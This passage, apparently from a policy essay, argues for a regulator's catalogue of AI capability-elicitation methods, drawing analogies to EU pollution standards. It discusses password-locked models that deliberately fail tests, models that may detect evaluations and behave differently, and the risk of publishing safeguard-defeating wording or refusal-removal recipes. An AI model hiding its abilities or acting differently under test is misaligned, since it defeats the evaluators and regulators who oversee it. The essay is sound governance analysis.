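An inspector can measure how much dust escapes from a chimney without relying on the operator's opinion of the filter, but no instrument measures how much ability a test has missed. Better elicitation also gives a company a more worrying score, whereas a better filter improves a factory's reading, so a simple limit on test scores would reward weak testing.

Regulators can estimate what a method misses, but only in some cases. Researchers could train a model to solve 80% of a set of tasks when the prompt contains a password and to fail otherwise, then give it to testers who do not know the password. If the listed method raises the score to 60%, it has missed 20 percentage points. Testers could also apply each new method to older models to see what earlier tests missed, much as UK AISI did when it raised its token limits. Pollution control has a milder version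 of this problem, as the disputed mercury figures from chlorine plants showed.

These checks don't remove the difficulty, because a skill that researchers have hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one that appears only with the right scaffold. The Network also warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and that they may detect them without their output mentioning it. A court or regulator can therefore use a catalogue to judge whether testers made the required effort, which is what an obligation of conduct demands. But a low score, even from tests that follow the catalogue, doesn't establish the upper limit of a model's ability.

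### Methods that age within months

EU factory limits can lag more than twelve years behind the best practice, and elicitation changes much faster. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which covers rules for measuring training costs and computing power, recommends that regulators revisit such standards every three or six months. None of the pollution schemes is updated nearly that often, and Schuett and colleagues name as a main weakness of specific rules that they quickly become outdated.

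But an entry would be far shorter than an EU reference document, which describes an entire industry. If thirty entries were each reviewed twice a year, staff would do sixty short reviews, many ending in a renewal or a changed figure. The expiry date gives the AI Office a reason to finish on time, because an expired entry would stop protecting companies and they would press for a new one. The EU's directive has no penalty for missing its eight-year target. If UK AISI is right that elicitation experiments could help forecast what later models will be able to do, reviewers could sometimes raise the minimum before weak tests had misled anyone.

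Companies could fairly raise the opposite complaint, that requirements would change in the middle of a test. The Network's advice on numbering test versions suggests a solution. A change from 1.0 to 1.1 would mark an addition that does not affect tests already under way. A change to 2.0 would mean that the old method misses significant ability, and companies would have to repeat the test within a fixed period. For a model already on the market, the Code's duty to update a report when the state of the art materially improves could serve the same purpose.

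Frequent updating would still fail if the AI Office lacked the staff to do it, and Soder and Prović named the office's capacity as one of the main challenges for the Code. A legislature unwilling to fund permanent reviewers would do better to keep the general duty and publish only the rules that rarely change.

### What publication gives away

A catalogue of the best ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities would also help people who want to misuse those abilities, for example by listing methods for getting around safeguards. Publication could spoil the tests too. If the final tasks appear online, they may end up in the next model's training data, and testers could then no longer tell whether the model had solved a task or remembered the answer.

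Publishing most of the invented entry would help criminals little, because they already know that agents work better with a command line and more time. The sensitive parts are the test tasks, the wording that defeats particular safeguards and the recipes for fine-tuning a model on weapons-related work. The tasks should stay out of the catalogue entirely. The wording and recipes belong in a confidential section, like the restricted layer that The Future Society proposes for its register. A public entry might require testers to remove the model's refusals and confirm that it no longer declines the task, while the confidential section describes how to remove them.

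Secrecy weakens the outside scrutiny that Eder and colleagues consider essential, because rival companies and academics could not challenge a confidential method that does not work. It would also be unfair to fault a company for ignoring a method it was not allowed to read, so every company with the duty would need access, including those that have not signed the Code. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. In the most dangerous areas, such as biology, the AI Office might prefer to have government testers apply the secret methods themselves.

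### Knowledge held by the regulated firms

EU pollution experts depend on data from the companies they regulate, but they can compare hundreds of plants with many different owners. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and their employees probably know more than anyone about how to get the best out of them. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that industry participation significantly shaped the Code. Companies could supply the catalogue with methods they find convenient and withhold the revealing ones.

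ARI accepts that companies have the deepest expertise but distinguishes "input" from "authorship". Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would also draw on independent research, technical analysis by CAISI and what government examiners learn inside the companies, and it would not be bound by industry custom. This is a good answer as long as the regulator has independent sources, and some exist for elicitation. UK AISI and Irregular published the evidence on large token budgets without needing a company to volunteer its internal results.

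The catalogue should also not rely on voluntary contributions, which left unknown gaps in the American clearinghouse of air permits. Under the Code, companies must already report how they elicited each model. If one company's report shows that a new scaffold doubled its score, the AI Office could ask the others to try a similar one without naming the source. Anonymity offers little protection among so few companies, and details such as the scaffold's code may be valuable trade secrets, so the catalogue entry could describe only the general technique and the expected gain. A company could still avoid looking for better methods, because finding one would make its model look more dangerous and raise the standard for everyone. Outside testers reduce this problem more than any reporting duty does.

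### When the minimum becomes the norm

Before 2024, authorities set most EU factory limits at the lenient end of the BAT ranges. Similarly, a company that can satisfy the regulator with five elicitation attempts may see no reason to try a sixth, even if its engineers suspect that more effort would change the result. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage this box-ticking attitude.

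ARI proposes that standards should never fall below a level already set, and that what companies have proved feasible should inform the minimum without capping it. One company's stronger practice could then raise the requirement for all. A rising minimum helps over time, but it does little within a single cycle, and it may discourage companies from demonstrating practices that will later become compulsory. It could also preserve expensive steps that no longer reveal anything. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink, but the regulator would have trouble showing that the margin had held for elicitation, because nobody can measure the remaining gap.

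A better safeguard is to make the presumption depend on the company's own behaviour. The "tools" row of the invented entry requires the company to test with any stronger scaffold it uses or sells. For example, a company could not rely on the entry if it advertised that its agent solves 60% of a public programming test with an elaborate scaffold but measured dangerous abilities with a simple one. Checking this would mostly mean comparing the company's sales material with its safety report.

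The risk that a catalogue sets a low norm also has to be compared with present practice. Most developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison disclosed nothing about their elicitation methods. If some of them were doing very little, even a modest minimum would be an improvement. But at a company that already tests far beyond the catalogue entry, managers might cut the extra work once the official minimum looks sufficient.

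### Expert judgement, outside testing and safety margins

The AI Office could do without a catalogue and ask experts to judge each company's testing on its merits. *Lessons from complexity theory* finds notable advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators discretion, and expert judgement can easily handle unusual models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes judgements of this kind. One of its criteria is whether a developer justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of likely attackers. A developer that named prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but did not connect them to any attacker, scored 50%.

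That is a sensible verdict, but another panel might have given 30% or 70%, and the developer could not easily tell what would have earned full marks. US officials who issue case-by-case air permits face the same difficulty, and they use earlier decisions as a guide. A catalogue would give judges a similar point of comparison. Schuett and colleagues would still put expert judgement first for now, because they assume regulators are better at assessing company practice than at writing detailed rules. Their argument is strong for prompts and scaffolds, where good methods transfer poorly from one model to the next, but weaker for budgets, repeated attempts and record-keeping, where testers now have evidence or broad agreement.

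Outside testing deals more directly with the incentive to find little. Under ARI's plan, government teams would test models against the standards and inspect companies' practices from the start. Private verifiers would take on more of the work only if a capable market develops. Each developer would eventually choose one verifier, and the government would assign another. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would license independent organisations to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, instead of writing technical standards into law.

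But outside testers also need to know how much effort is enough. If one verifier used the weak settings in the example above and another followed the entry, they would report 12% and 46% for the same model, and a developer allowed to choose its verifier would have a reason to prefer the first. A verifier with only a week's access might also report a low score through no fault of its own. Outside testing and a catalogue work best together, because testers would discover which entries are out of date and could use the entries to argue for the time and access they need.

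A safety margin is an allowance added to a test score because every test misses something. If the danger threshold is 30% and the allowance is 10 points, a company must act when the model scores 20%. This approach is simple and needs no agreement on methods, but the right allowance depends on how weak the test was. In the example, 10 points would have raised the company's 12% to 22%, still below the threshold. An allowance of 34 points would have covered the gap, but it would put every model above the threshold, including one that solved no tasks.

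*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more flexible version, modelled on Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Safety buffers would tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. This is partly because developers can plan their releases around a fixed threshold. Similarly, the allowance could grow with the age of a catalogue entry. If it grew by two percentage points for every month since the last review, a score of 24% would count as 32% after four months and trigger the safeguards. The two-point figure would be a guess at first, but reviewers could correct it at each revision by running the new method on older models and measuring how much the previous version had missed.
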